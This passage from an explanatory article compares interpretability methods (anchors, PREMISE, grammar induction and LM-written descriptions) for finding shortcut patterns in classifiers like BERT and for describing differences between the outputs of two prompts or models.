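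These gaps are consistent with BERT using the pattern, but pairs that break a strong pattern may also be unusual or hard for other reasons. A more direct test is to edit the pattern into a text and see whether the output changes. Friedman and colleagues did this for three patterns in SNLI, using pairs that BERT had originally classified correctly. In one example, the first sentence describes two black dogs on a beach, and the second mentions dogs playing with a ball. Making the ball white introduces the opposites "black" and "white" without creating a contradiction.

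Edits of this kind led BERT to predict "contradiction" in 71.1 per cent of cases. Adding an adjective, which is usually associated with the label "neutral", misled it in 45.6 per cent. Replacing a word with a more general one, such as "man" with "person", misled it in 21.8 per cent. A case counted as a failure if any of its edited versions misled BERT, and many cases had several, so these rates exaggerate the effect of a single edit. Before attributing the failures to the patterns, one would also want to know how often equally large but unrelated edits change the prediction.

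Friedman and colleagues ran neither test on the movie ratings, so their counts establish the correlation for that shortcut but not that any classifier relies on it. To test this, they could replace the bad rating in each of the 429 reviews with a good one, run the classifier again and average the change. This would take at most 858 model calls and would not require anyone to read an explanation.

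Even if a classifier uses the rating, a scathing review may stay negative after the rating is removed because the other words are sufficient, just as deleting one word doesn't change the output of the "or" spam filter. The rating's effect is easier to detect by measuring the change in the logit or by testing reviews with little other evidence. Some patterns, such as "how many" in a question, can't be removed without changing the text's meaning. Editing a whole pattern, like scoring a phrase, also doesn't show whether its words act together.

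The main advantage of patterns over attribution methods is that a pattern suggests which edit to try. For two SNLI pairs that BERT misclassified, Integrated Gradients highlighted individual words but not how they were connected. In each pair, the grammar identified a prepositional phrase that appeared in only one sentence, and deleting that phrase corrected the prediction. Two examples can't establish that grammars are better in general, and Friedman and colleagues leave a quantitative comparison to future work.

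### What the searches cost

Each method avoids most of the 200 million pairs in a different way. Anchors contain only words from one text, but finding them takes many model calls for each text. PREMISE looks at pairs across the whole vocabulary, discards those whose words rarely occur together, and makes no further model calls, but its running time still grows with the square of the vocabulary size. A grammar produces roughly as many subtrees as there are words in the collection, so scoring them takes little compute, and most of the compute goes into training the grammar.

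| | Anchors | PREMISE | Grammar induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from | one text and the model | texts marked right or wrong | texts and their labels |
| Words with gaps between them | yes | yes | not within a sentence |
| Word order | no | no | yes |
| Alternatives | no | similar words | phrases under the same symbol |
| Example of running time | 34 seconds per IMDB review on average | under 4 hours for 16,000 sentences | 12 to 24 hours for 64,000 sentence pairs |

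The times come from different tasks and computers, so only large differences are meaningful. Lopardo and Garreau measured the anchors figure with simple classifiers, for which LIME took 0.7 seconds. Hedderich and colleagues compared anchors and PREMISE directly on the mistakes of the name-marking model. Anchors took several days on a modern graphics processor and produced 4,100 rules, many of them redundant. PREMISE took less than four hours on a desktop computer and produced 190. *MAnchors* (2025) describes a method intended to speed up anchors by reusing and adapting stored rules.

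Grammars for sentence pairs required four graphics processors, and the computing time grows with the cube of each sentence's length. Friedman and colleagues therefore had to leave out the longest pairs, which made up about 20 per cent of SNLI and 30 per cent of the Quora questions.

### Comparing prompts and models

Generated text has no correct label, but the same search can compare outputs from two prompts or two models. Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025) use PREMISE this way in *What's the Difference?* and call the approach Spotlight. When they asked a Llama model for stories about a doctor, 73 per cent of the doctors were women. When they named the doctor Smith, the pattern "He, he" appeared and 99 per cent were men.

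The objection about correlation is weaker here because the researchers changed only the prompt, so any systematic difference between the outputs must come from that change. A pattern may still describe only part of the difference.

Long patterns remain hard to find. In a test with known differences of up to ten words between formal and informal emails, PREMISE had an F1 score of 0.37, and the other methods that could process the texts scored 0. A common mistake was to find only most of a phrase, such as "hope, email, finds, well" without "I" and "you". The language models in the study, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, couldn't process enough text for this test.

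The study also found that people struggle to make such comparisons without help. Fifty participants compared two groups of ten texts, each at most 30 words long. Without being shown a pattern, only 25 per cent noticed that stories about farms in Kansas and Kenya mentioned different crops, while 54 per cent reported differences that weren't systematic. Showing the pattern made the crop difference much easier to find. The task would probably be harder with realistic outputs, which are longer.

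### Descriptions written by language models

Some differences between collections have no fixed vocabulary. A model may have become more evasive, for instance, without using any particular words more often. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) proposes having a language model write a description, such as "is military-related", that is true more often of one collection than of another. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) adds the user's goal to the input, so that descriptions have to be relevant as well as true. In its tests, this produced relevant descriptions 31 per cent more often. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) takes its candidate descriptions from sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal states into many separate concepts, and tests many candidates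 together.

A language model can easily write a plausible but false description. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, guard against this by testing each description on new responses. One language model is given 20 pairs of responses from an original and a modified model and describes the difference. A second is given the description and a single new response, without being told which model wrote it, and rates which of the two models the response fits better. A description passes only if these ratings separate the two models after correcting for the number of descriptions tested.

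To check the method, Pope and colleagues secretly gave a model one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without one. In all four runs for each persona, at least one description identified it, and on average 65 per cent of the prompt groups produced such a description. The method also distinguished large changes from small ones. On one set of prompts, 108 of 135 descriptions passed after a Llama model had learned from another model's written reasoning, compared with 41 after researchers had edited particular facts in a model.

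These descriptions can express much more than a list of words, but every count depends on a language model's judgement of which texts fit. Counting an exact phrase doesn't require that judgement, so anyone with the IMDB reviews can search for "3 out of 10" and get the same number.
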